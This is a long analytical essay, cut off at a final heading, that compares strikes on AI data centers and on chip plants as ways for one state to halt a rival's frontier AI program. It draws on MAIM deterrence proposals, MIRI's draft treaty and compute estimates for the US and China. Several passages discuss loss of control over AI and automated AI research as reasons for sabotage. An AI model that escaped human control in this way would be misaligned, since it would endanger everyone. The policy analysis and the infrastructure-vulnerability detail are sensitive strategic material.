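# Striking AI data centers versus striking chip plants

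## Two ways to cut an AI program's computing power

A frontier AI program is a company's or a state's effort to build the most capable AI models. It needs a great deal of computing power, or compute, which comes from AI chips such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend processors. In recent years, several writers on AI and international security have discussed whether one state might use force to stop another's program, out of fear that it would give its owner lasting dominance or produce an AI that nobody could control. An attacker could cut the program's compute by striking the data centers where its chips already run or the plants that make new chips.

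Compute matters this much because of how developers make AI models today. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, which run to hundreds of billions or more, through an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and models trained with more operations have generally been more capable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. It estimates that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to perform 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that the paper places near the state of the art in August 2025, took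 about three times as many operations, so training it on sixteen chips would have taken about six years. On 16,000 chips, it would have taken a little over two days if the work divided perfectly.

Developers also improve their algorithms. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about two-thirds each year. A program with fixed compute would therefore keep improving as long as its researchers kept finding better methods.

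### From wafer to server

An AI chip starts in a logic fab, a factory that forms processor circuits on thin silicon discs called wafers. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips but leaves this step to TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC holds around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

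The processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that sits right beside it, to supply data fast enough. Three companies produce HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory into one AI chip. TSMC calls its version of this step CoWoS and controls essentially all the capacity for it. Manufacturers then test the chip, mount it on a board and build it into a server with ordinary processors and network equipment. The server can start running once a data center has a rack, power and cooling ready for it.

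The three principal bottlenecks of AI chip production are logic wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, a set of estimates from a research group that tracks the industry. Supply of all three has been tight since 2023, and a shortage of any one limits the output of finished chips. The steps also take time. At the end of September 2025, some of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, had left the logic fab but had not yet received their memory or packaging.

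Buyers can partly protect themselves by stockpiling components. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38 percent of the world's HBM supply did not go to any of the four big designers that Epoch AI tracks (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon). Epoch AI interprets this figure cautiously, but the figure fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before American export controls took effect.

By the same estimates, the four designers spent roughly $53 billion on chip components in 2025. That sum excludes networking, cooling, power equipment, land and buildings. A strike on a data center would destroy much of this along with the chips, and the owner would have to replace it before new chips could run.

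### Stock and flow

The AI chips already installed in data centers are the stock of compute. The flow is the new AI chips that logic fabs, HBM plants and packaging plants (together, the chip plants) produce in a given period. Analysts add up chips of different makes by converting them into H100-equivalents, units of compute equal to one Nvidia H100. The result depends a little on the measure of speed used. Epoch AI compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, while Scher and colleagues use 16-bit arithmetic in their draft treaty.

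In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total of AI computing power at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The chips alone, without servers and buildings, would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average power consumption of New York City. The total is based on sales and deliveries, so it slightly overstates the computing power in use, since some chips will not yet have been installed. A later Epoch AI analysis, *Largest AI Data Center*, gives a total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents for March 31, 2026.

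Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Another Epoch AI estimate is that the stock tripled in 2025, when the compute installed was 2.7 times the amount installed in 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the latest yearly growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold. If the stock has kept growing 2.6-fold to 3.3-fold a year, the March total had roughly doubled by the end of November 2026.

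These rates affect the choice of target because new chips can replace those destroyed in a data center, whereas a strike on chip plants leaves the installed chips running. Suppose a program starts the year with one unit of compute and adds two more by December, tripling its total as the world did in 2025. If an attacker destroyed the original unit on January 1 but the plants kept delivering, the program would still end the year with two units, provided it had somewhere to install them. If the attacker stopped the plants instead, the program would end the year with only the original unit, but that unit would have run all year.

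Three factors weaken a strike on the existing stock of chips alone. First, a leading company can grow faster than the world does. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so each year's new chips make up a larger share of its computing power than of the world's. Second, much of the world's AI compute belongs to or serves others besides the leading labs, so a program that lost its own data centers might rent or requisition capacity from other owners without waiting for new chips. Third, newer chips are often more capable than their H100-equivalent ratings indicate. Li found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times over the year in which raw compute grew 2.6 times.

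Striking chip plants leaves a program's existing chips in place, and that stock can be very large. Its owner can still adopt better algorithms and move chips from serving customers to training. Scher and colleagues estimate that chips usually last only a few years, but that is a long time in this field. They also respond to the view that treaty inspectors need not hunt for old chips because new production will soon swamp them, arguing that the risk comes from the absolute number of chips outside anyone's control, however small their share of the total. The same reasoning applies to military strikes. Nobody knows in advance how much compute the dangerous step requires. If a program already has enough, stopping chip plants does nothing to prevent that step, but if it still needs several more doublings, the plants matter far more than its current data centers.

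### Who has proposed force, and against what

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published an op-ed in *TIME* that called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement broke the moratorium, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay on deterrence, opens with that line. Such a strike would destroy part of the existing stock of computing power to enforce a rule that a group of states had already adopted.

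The proposal that has since drawn the most discussion requires no such rule. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a superintelligence project endangers rival states because its owner may gain the means to disarm them or may lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI.) Rivals will therefore sabotage such a project before it is complete, the paper argues, and because each state expects this, it has reason to hold back. The paper calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. It describes MAIM as already existing between AI powers and asks governments to make it more stable.

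They worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI research runs without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does first-rate research at 100 times human speed. Even if research sped up only tenfold overall, a decade of progress would take a year. These copies would need chips to run on, which is one reason the stock of chips matters after training ends.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder of possible responses, which rises from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centers to broader hostilities. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They list chip plants among the possible targets of covert sabotage, but the physical attacks they describe are on data centers. Because the scheme depends on large data centers staying vulnerable, they would like governments to agree not to fortify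 them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses by treaty in 1972.

MIRI's essay accepts that states will not sit by while a rival builds superintelligence, but disputes that MAIM would deter the rival. It lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, including a red line that the deterring state can monitor, a credible ability to carry out the threat, and a threatened harm that outweighs what the other side hopes to gain. MIRI finds that MAIM falls short on all three. A red line at fully automated AI research would come at the last possible moment, and a foreign government would struggle to tell when a rival had crossed it because automation is gradual. The threat is also too weak. Developers can restore a saved copy of a model after sabotage, and an attacker would find it hard to reach enough of the hardware, so the likely result is a delay. A state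 that believes world dominance is at stake will accept that. To deter it, the attacker would have to threaten things other than AI, which is a far more dangerous kind of deterrence.

The MIRI essay cites tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects and neither side stopped. This is weak evidence because the results of such games largely reflect the assumptions of their designers and players, and the essay acknowledges that the sample is small. The argument about coverage is stronger and can be checked against real attacks and accidents.

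MIRI's alternative is to draw the red line much earlier, at advanced chip fabrication or at the concentration of compute in data centers. Other states can monitor factories and large buildings more easily than a research team's progress. But the regime would prevent advanced AI development altogether, along with some of its benefits, whereas MAIM would allow much of that development. A red line at chip fabrication defines only what would provoke a response, and the response would not necessarily target a chip plant. A government might respond to a forbidden fab with sanctions or a threat to something else.

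Hendrycks and Khoja replied to MIRI and other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They argue that deterrence often works with vague red lines, and that most projections give a recursion months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to act. On delay, they largely change their claim. They say MAIM can be useful even against a rival that presses on, because each step up the escalation ladder warns the rival, and because protecting a project from sabotage uses up resources that would otherwise go into research. This does not answer an objection they cite from Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and colleagues, that a state that gives up its program loses about as much as one whose program the enemy wrecks, so the threat gives it little reason to give up. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state would not in practice persist in the face of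 such a response, but no case has yet tested that prediction.

Hendrycks and Khoja's reply also mentions the flow of new hardware. They list several weaknesses of present AI development, including data centers that are too large and hot to put underground easily and supply chains for the best AI hardware that powerful states could block for months or years. They do not compare these two weaknesses.

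MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 deals with both in much more detail. Under Article V, states would have 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities open to inspection. Article VI covers the flow of new chips, including HBM, which inspectors would follow from fabrication through packaging to the data center. Any plant where they could not do this would have to halt production. The Executive Council, at first the United States and China alone, could also cap the number of AI chips made worldwide each year. Scher and colleagues propose tighter controls on chip-making equipment than on chips, because a chip lasts a few years, while a state that left the treaty could keep making chips in its fabs for much longer. They considered banning all new AI chips and kept the ban as a fallback in case monitoring proves infeasible.

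Article XII of the draft treaty allows force as a last resort, after measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council, although states may skip these in an emergency. The permitted "protective actions" include military action to disable or destroy AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate, and cannot be a pretext for annexation or regime change. The article covers hardware and facilities "directly enabling AI development" and does not mention chip plants. But its grounds for action include breaches of Article VI, which governs chip production, at least where the evidence points to an attempt at superintelligence, so a secret or uninspected chip plant could fall within its terms. Consolidating the chips also makes them easier to reach. The commentary describes this as an advantage because a credible ability to disable the chips helps deter states from breaking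 out of the treaty.

### Five tests

None of these authors compares the two targets directly. Five questions allow a comparison, and what happened to real data centers and factories can help answer them.

The number of sites comes first because, as MIRI points out, an attacker must reach enough of the capacity to matter. Epoch AI's open database, *AI data centers*, lists 86 sites that together account for an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. Protection includes both hardening sites, for example by burying or reinforcing them, and spreading the same capacity over more of them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an underground data center to take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, so one drawback of burying a site is that it delays the owner's own program.

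Harm to others includes casualties and the loss of goods and services unrelated to the program. Hendrycks and colleagues want large data centers built far from cities to limit this harm. Scher and colleagues leave such a rule out of their draft because they expect states could usually shut data centers down without much collateral damage. Chip plants raise a wider problem because some of the manufacturing processes used for AI chips also produce smartphone chips.

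The target's location determines which other countries an attack involves. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72 percent of the compute delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States. Most of the world's AI chips come from Taiwan, so a strike on the flow of new chips may land in a third country that is neither the attacker nor the owner of the program. The last test, delay, is how much later the program reaches a given level of compute or capability because of the strike. A program can lose many chips with little delay if replacements are already on their way.

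## The American program: data centers at home, chips from East Asia

The United States hosts most of the world's AI compute but makes only a small part of the chips. An attack on its data centers would have to reach many sites on American soil. Cutting off the supply of new chips would mean striking a handful of companies whose main plants are in Taiwan and South Korea, both American partners.

### How many data centers

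Epoch AI's figure of 86 sites with 44 percent of the world's AI compute dates from September 2026. By the end of November it was tracking 99 sites, some of them unfinished, with room for 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. In mid-November, 76 sites were operating and 20 were under construction, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, which uses Epoch AI's data.

Epoch AI builds its database of data centers from satellite images and building permits. It counts a group of buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are close together, usually within 10 kilometers. The database began in late 2025 with 13 American sites and about 15 percent of world compute (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). By July 2026 it covered more than 60 sites and 27 percent of world compute (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Much of that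 rise comes from researchers adding sites that already existed, so it is not evidence that the world's compute is becoming more concentrated.

The five largest sites are all in the United States and have a combined capacity of about 4.85 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's November figures. The world total was 20.2 million on March 31. At recent growth rates of 2.6-fold to 3.3-fold a year, it would have reached 38 to 45 million by the end of November, which gives the five sites a share of 11 to 13 percent. The March figures give a similar share without a projection. The five sites that were largest on March 31 had about 2.1 million H100-equivalents, or 10 percent of the world total, according to Epoch AI's site records.

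The largest site's share of world compute also seems stable. It is now 3 to 4 percent, about the same share as the biggest site held in March. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, the same rate Emberson found for the world's total stock. Epoch AI expects the largest site to reach about 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, two and a half times today's record. If the world's stock keeps growing at its recent pace, it will grow at least as much by then.

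The five largest sites can draw about 4.4 gigawatts together, or about 880 megawatts each on average, while the other 94 average about 120 megawatts. If the five held 12 percent of world compute in September, the other 81 sites on the list at that time held about 32 percent, an average of 0.4 percent each.

As of September, Epoch AI had not mapped the sites that hold more than half of the world's compute. Only three of the 86 mapped sites are Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualization of the same data, attributes to the limits of open sources. But China has only about 10 percent of world compute, so its missing sites cannot account for all the unmapped compute. The United States has received 72 percent of deliveries since 2022, so it would have more than a quarter of the world total in unmapped sites even if every mapped site were American. If each unmapped site held 0.4 percent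 of the total, there would be about 70 of them in the United States. The true number is probably higher, because Epoch AI started with the largest sites and the missing ones are likely to be smaller.

The chips are spread out for several reasons, one of which is age. In August 2024 the largest site held only about 80,000 H100-equivalents, so chips bought before then went into buildings that are small by today's standards. Age explains only a little of the spread, because chips sold before 2025 make up roughly a sixth of the current stock.

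Electricity probably matters more. The largest site can draw 1,246 megawatts for its computing equipment alone, about as much as a mid-sized city, and few places have that much power to spare. Ownership matters too, because the biggest owners each build their own sites. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of world compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent early in 2024. In June 2026, Epoch AI's sample included 13 working Google sites, with about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in total and at most about 310,000 at any one site.

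Companies can often spread AI computing across many sites. Training a single large model goes best when the chips are close together, but each customer request needs only a small group of chips, so a company can handle requests wherever it has found power and land.

Some of the American program's compute is abroad. Epoch AI lists sites in Malaysia, and OpenAI is due to use a campus in the United Arab Emirates. Epoch AI expected the campus's first phase, of about 250,000 H100-equivalents, in December 2026, and the campus is planned to grow to about 2 million by January 2028. So even an attack limited to data centers could involve a third country.

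### Who uses the chips

The companies that build the most capable models use less than half of this compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concluded in May that the five developers with the most compute together probably had under half of the world total at the end of 2025. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much each of the five had. The last column of the table divides these estimates by the 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks were running worldwide at that time.

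| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

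The central estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of the 16 million running at the end of 2025. That share depends on how soon chips start running after they are sold. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, and the 16 million figure assumes a delay of one quarter. If the delay is two quarters, only about 12 million were running, and the five developers had about half.

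Cloud customers, makers of less advanced models, companies that run freely available models, and the systems that choose what people see on social media use much of the rest. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and its internal products take part of the remainder. Third-party estimates for mid-2025 split Meta's chips about equally between frontier AI and the systems that recommend posts and ads.

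OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* attributes virtually all of their computing capacity to cloud partners, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. An attack on OpenAI's program would therefore destroy other companies' property, and possibly capacity that serves uninvolved customers.

Individual developers' computing power is much more concentrated than the country's as a whole. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI had about 550,000 of its 615,000 H100-equivalents in two data centers. Anthropic had around 500,000, about 40 percent of its total, at one Amazon campus. OpenAI's largest site in Epoch AI's records, which it shared with Microsoft, had about 370,000, roughly a fifth of what OpenAI used. An attacker might need to hit only a few sites to set back one company.

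Holding the company back would be harder, because AI compute changes hands quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of one SpaceXAI data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year. If two competitors can make such a deal as ordinary business, a government could presumably pool whatever chips survived an attack.

A developer may also need only part of its compute to continue its research. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between R&D and serving users. Epoch AI estimates that one million H100-equivalents would let a lab do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at the same time. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far behind current models, but the estimate gives an idea of how much work a surviving fraction of a lab's compute could do.

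The leading developers' share of the world's running compute is likely to rise. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20 percent of it at the end of 2025. In an Epoch AI scenario, the two start from 20 percent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration and doubts that such growth can last much beyond the next few years. If something like it happened, a frontier program would have less outside capacity to fall back on, and strikes on data centers would do more lasting damage than they would today.

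### How quickly data centers go up

Epoch AI finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Sites in its database take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Companies start using a campus before all of it is finished. One campus that serves OpenAI had no working chips in late June 2025, about 130,000 H100-equivalents by the end of September and just over a million by November 2026.

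Replacing the chips themselves would take less time, as long as the plants kept running. At the growth rates above, the world adds as much compute every five to seven weeks as the five largest sites now hold. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in its third quarter of 2026. That is more than the largest data center in the world contains.

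New chips also start work quickly once they have a building. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, reported about three months between delivery and first revenue in May 2025, and had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. The shortage after an attack would therefore be of buildings with power and cooling. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold 2026), published by the research firm BloombergNEF, reports that more than 23 gigawatts of data center capacity was under construction at 831 sites worldwide at the end of September 2025, about three quarters of it in the United States. This count includes data centers of every kind, some of which could not hold AI chips without changes. But a program that lost its largest sites would be waiting at least partly for buildings that others had already begun, so its delay could be well short of the two years that a new campus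 takes.

### Four manufacturers

Nearly all the new chips depend on TSMC and the three makers of HBM (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). These companies put several production buildings on one campus, so the number of plants depends on how they are counted, but few companies and countries are involved under any method.

WireScreen, a company that sells business intelligence, estimates that Taiwan fabricated about 90 percent of leading-edge AI chips in 2025, South Korea about 6 percent, the United States 3 percent and China 1 percent. The figure for Taiwan is consistent with TSMC's share of the market for advanced logic chips.

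TSMC has been making advanced chips at its first Arizona fab since late 2024, and it is now adding much more there. Morgan (2026), in *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*, reports that in July the company announced four further Arizona fabs for its most advanced processes, at a cost of $100 billion. This took its planned American investment to $265 billion over several years. A fab for the 3-nanometer generation was already part of the Arizona plan, alongside new ones in Taiwan and Japan. (The names of these generations, such as 5, 3 and 2 nanometers, no longer measure anything on the chip, but a lower number means a newer process.)

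A processor made in Arizona must be packaged before it is a finished AI chip, and in 2025 TSMC sent such processors back to Taiwan for that step. The company plans to build two packaging plants in Arizona, but until they can handle the output of the American fabs, those fabs do little to reduce the American program's dependence on Taiwan.

Most HBM comes from South Korea, where SK Hynix and Samsung have their main memory plants. Micron, an American company, has made its HBM mainly in Japan and Taiwan. In 2024, SK Hynix announced an HBM packaging plant in Indiana, and Micron is building memory fabs in the United States. For now, an attack meant to cut off the supply of chips to American data centers would mainly hit Taiwan and South Korea. Any strike on Taiwan would also bear on the long debate there and in Washington over what should happen to TSMC's plants in a war.

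### Where production has slack

The three parts of an AI chip differ greatly in spare supply. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the four largest designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and of its HBM, measured by value, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. Advanced logic here means wafers made with 3- to 5-nanometer processes, which are also used for smartphone and PC processors.

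The world made 3.2 to 3.5 million such wafers in the period, so the four designers used around 400,000. If an accident or attack halved the output of advanced logic, the designers would need about a quarter of the remaining wafers to make as many AI chips as before. They could get them if makers of phones, PCs and network equipment gave up enough of their share. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), AI companies in 2025 could get more logic wafers by outbidding these customers, without waiting for new plants. A government could order the same change, but only if it had authority over the plant or the agreement of the country where the plant stands.

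Diverting capacity works best among TSMC's own plants, however, because engineers design a chip for one manufacturer's process and must rework and test the design before another company can make it. If Taiwan's production stopped, the remaining tenth of the world's advanced logic would nearly match what AI chips used in 2025, but much of it would be at Samsung, which does not make most of the leading AI chips. Diverting that capacity to AI would also leave phone and PC makers with almost no supply.

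The margin is also shrinking. Nvidia's Rubin chips move to the 3-nanometer process, which phones use heavily, and Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious constraint over the next few years. According to Morgan's article, AI made up around a third of TSMC's revenue in mid-2026. Epoch AI's 12 percent is measured in wafers and covers an earlier period, so the two figures are compatible. Both are consistent with AI taking a growing share of TSMC's output.

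HBM makers sell almost entirely for AI, so HBM has no comparable pool of other users. In May 2026, Epoch AI described all three suppliers as effectively sold out and the shortage as likely to last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the lithography machines. If one supplier stopped production, the other two would have no idle lines to replace its output.

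Packaging is also almost entirely an AI business, although the pressure on it has eased. Around the start of 2025, the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. Their share later fell to 80 to 85 percent because TSMC expanded so quickly. Its estimated capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, nearly a fivefold increase.

So losing packaging capacity would have a very different effect from losing logic capacity. If half of CoWoS capacity disappeared while the designers were using 85 percent of it, they could make at most about 59 percent as many chips as before, even if they got all the remaining capacity. But a company that can increase its packaging capacity almost fivefold in two years can probably restore some of it faster than it could replace an advanced logic fab.

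Losing either logic production or packaging would not affect the American program immediately. Epoch AI assumes that a logic wafer leaves the fab about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before shipping. If logic production stopped today, chips made from wafers that had already left the fab would keep arriving for about four months. At a growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the world's stock would rise by about a third in that time. If packaging stopped instead, chips already packaged would keep arriving for about two months, and the stock would grow by about 16 percent.

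## The Chinese program: fewer chips, from home and abroad

Chinese companies have far less AI compute than American ones. They get it by buying the foreign chips that American export rules allow, acquiring smuggled ones, renting chips in data centers abroad, and using chips that Chinese companies make. An attacker would face different owners and territory in each case.

### How much compute

Aqib Zakaria adds up the four sources in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The article appeared in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Because records of smuggled and rented chips are poor, Zakaria estimated those with a simulation that drew each uncertain input at random from a plausible range 200,000 times.

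| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total equals about 14 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. In a second ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino instead estimated how much compute Chinese companies need to train their models and serve their users, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. He and Zakaria did not compare numbers until both had finished. Corvino says both estimates could still be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out, and Zakaria considers the total accurate only to within a factor of ten.

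Estimates of China's share differ mainly because they count different chips. The 10 percent share in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* covers only chips inside China, whether imported or made there. Without rented chips, Zakaria's total falls to 1.8 million, or 9 percent, which is close to that estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* also leaves out smuggled chips and gives just over 5 percent. Zakaria's upper bound of 4.8 million chips would be 24 percent.

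Official Chinese figures leave the country's total compute uncertain. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) reports a government total of 788 exaflops for June 2025, which is 788 billion billion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or roughly 800,000 H100s. A government speech that a reader cited under Zakaria's article gives 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025. China probably could not get enough chips to double its compute in six months, so the two figures may count different things.

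### Horinger

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centers at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated how much power its AI buildings can use from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Assuming that Huawei filled each building with chips it had sold about four months earlier, they estimated that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips were running there by November 2026. Together these are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

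That is about 7 percent of the compute at Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Cottier and Bye describe as the largest AI data center in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 170 megawatts for the site's computing equipment, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists 946 megawatts for the American site's 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Horinger therefore uses about two and a half times as much power for each unit of compute.

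Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center regions and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. One is another Huawei campus, at Wuhu. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts the other, which ByteDance may use, at 123,000 H100-equivalents. Together with Horinger, the two hold around 300,000. China had about 1.8 million on its own soil when Zakaria counted, and Huawei's output in 2026 may have raised that to about 2.7 million, so the three sites hold between a ninth and a sixth of the domestic stock. The five largest American sites hold about a sixth of American compute, so China's stock is not obviously more concentrated than America's. Even if every Chinese site were as large as Horinger, it would take 11 to 17 of them to hold half of the domestic stock, and most sites are smaller.

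China also has a greater shortage of chips than of buildings. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 1,000 Chinese data centers of all kinds with over 24 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. They warn that published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15. By their figures, China has over 40 percent of the American capacity but only about 14 percent of the American AI compute. In the development zone around Horinger, operators reportedly leave about a quarter of the racks empty. So a Chinese program that lost a large data center would probably have the space and wait for the chips, the reverse of the American case.

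### Foreign chips, bought and smuggled

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia designed weaker versions for Chinese customers, and each time the government tightened its rules to cover them. The last of these was the H20. By Zakaria's count, China bought about 1.5 million H20s, equal to only 224,000 H100s, before Washington stopped the sales in April 2025. But the H20 has a lot of memory bandwidth, and Zakaria thinks it may be better than the H100 at running finished models for users, so counting in H100-equivalents understates its value.

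In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. McGuire calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Actual supply has been far smaller. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports that Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China by early March 2026. Nvidia then paused production while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports, and used the capacity for American orders of its new Rubin chips. Later in March, its chief executive said that production for China would resume.

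American and Chinese orders compete for the same wafers, memory and packaging, so American rules require an exporter of H200s to show that the sale will not reduce the capacity available to customers in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

Smuggled chips come from the same plants but reach China indirectly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. Zakaria's lower estimate of 452,000 is just as uncertain. News of an alleged plot by Supermicro executives to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China raised the figure for 2025 alone from 240,000 to 312,000. Trade records provide some independent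 support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

### Chips rented abroad

American rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips that they are barred from buying. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which they accessed remotely. Chinese companies probably rent chips inside the United States too, but Carnegie expects them to prefer other countries, where Washington has less power to collect intelligence on them.

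Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute Chinese firms rent. Zakaria asked the four major American providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. The most uncertain item in Zakaria's estimate of about one million H100-equivalents is a cluster Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, gives only a lower bound of 670,000 and an upper bound of about 9 million. In October, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian news item based on a South China Morning Post report, gave one million for 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. An increase of 1.8 million in a year would be about twice what Huawei is making in 2026.

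Carnegie's finding suggests that Chinese companies can use this compute for large training runs. Zakaria doubts it, because signals take time to travel between China and the data centers. This objection seems weak, because chips used in training need to be close to one another, but their distance from the engineers matters little.

To destroy this part of the Chinese program's stock, an attacker would have to strike Malaysia or another third country, and in Johor the target would be an American company's cluster. The United States would have little reason to use force there. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues export licenses for chips, could require foreign data centers to refuse Chinese customers as a condition of getting American chips. Carnegie notes that the bureau has not historically used this power, probably because the government did not see remote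 access as an imminent threat.

### Chips made in China

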